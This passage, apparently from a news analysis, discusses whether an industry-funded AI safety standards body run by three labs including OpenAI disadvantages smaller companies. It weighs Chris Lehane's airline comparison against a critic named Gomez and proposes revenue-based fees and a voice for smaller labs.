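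Even well-meant standards can favour large companies, because much of the cost of meeting them does not depend on a company's size. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.05 percent of its revenue on them, while a lab with $50 million spends 10 percent. A new company might also have to show its unreleased model to a testing body funded by its largest competitors. If customers or governments began to require the body's approval, the company could not realistically opt out.

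Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, defended the three companies' work by saying that many industries, such as airlines, have cooperated on safety, Claims Journal reports. The labs can also point out that they asked for federal oversight first. OpenAI says that it still wants stronger public institutions to test models before release, and that labs' collective action should accompany government measures.

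These replies make it less likely that safety is only a pretext, but they leave open who should write the rules. Airlines cooperate under a government regulator that decides who may fly, whereas the labs now plan to go ahead without one. Gomez has a commercial interest too, since weaker rules would cost his company less. The Standards Authority could answer much of his objection by giving smaller labs and independent experts real votes, basing fees on revenue, and applying its most expensive tests only to models with dangerous abilities.
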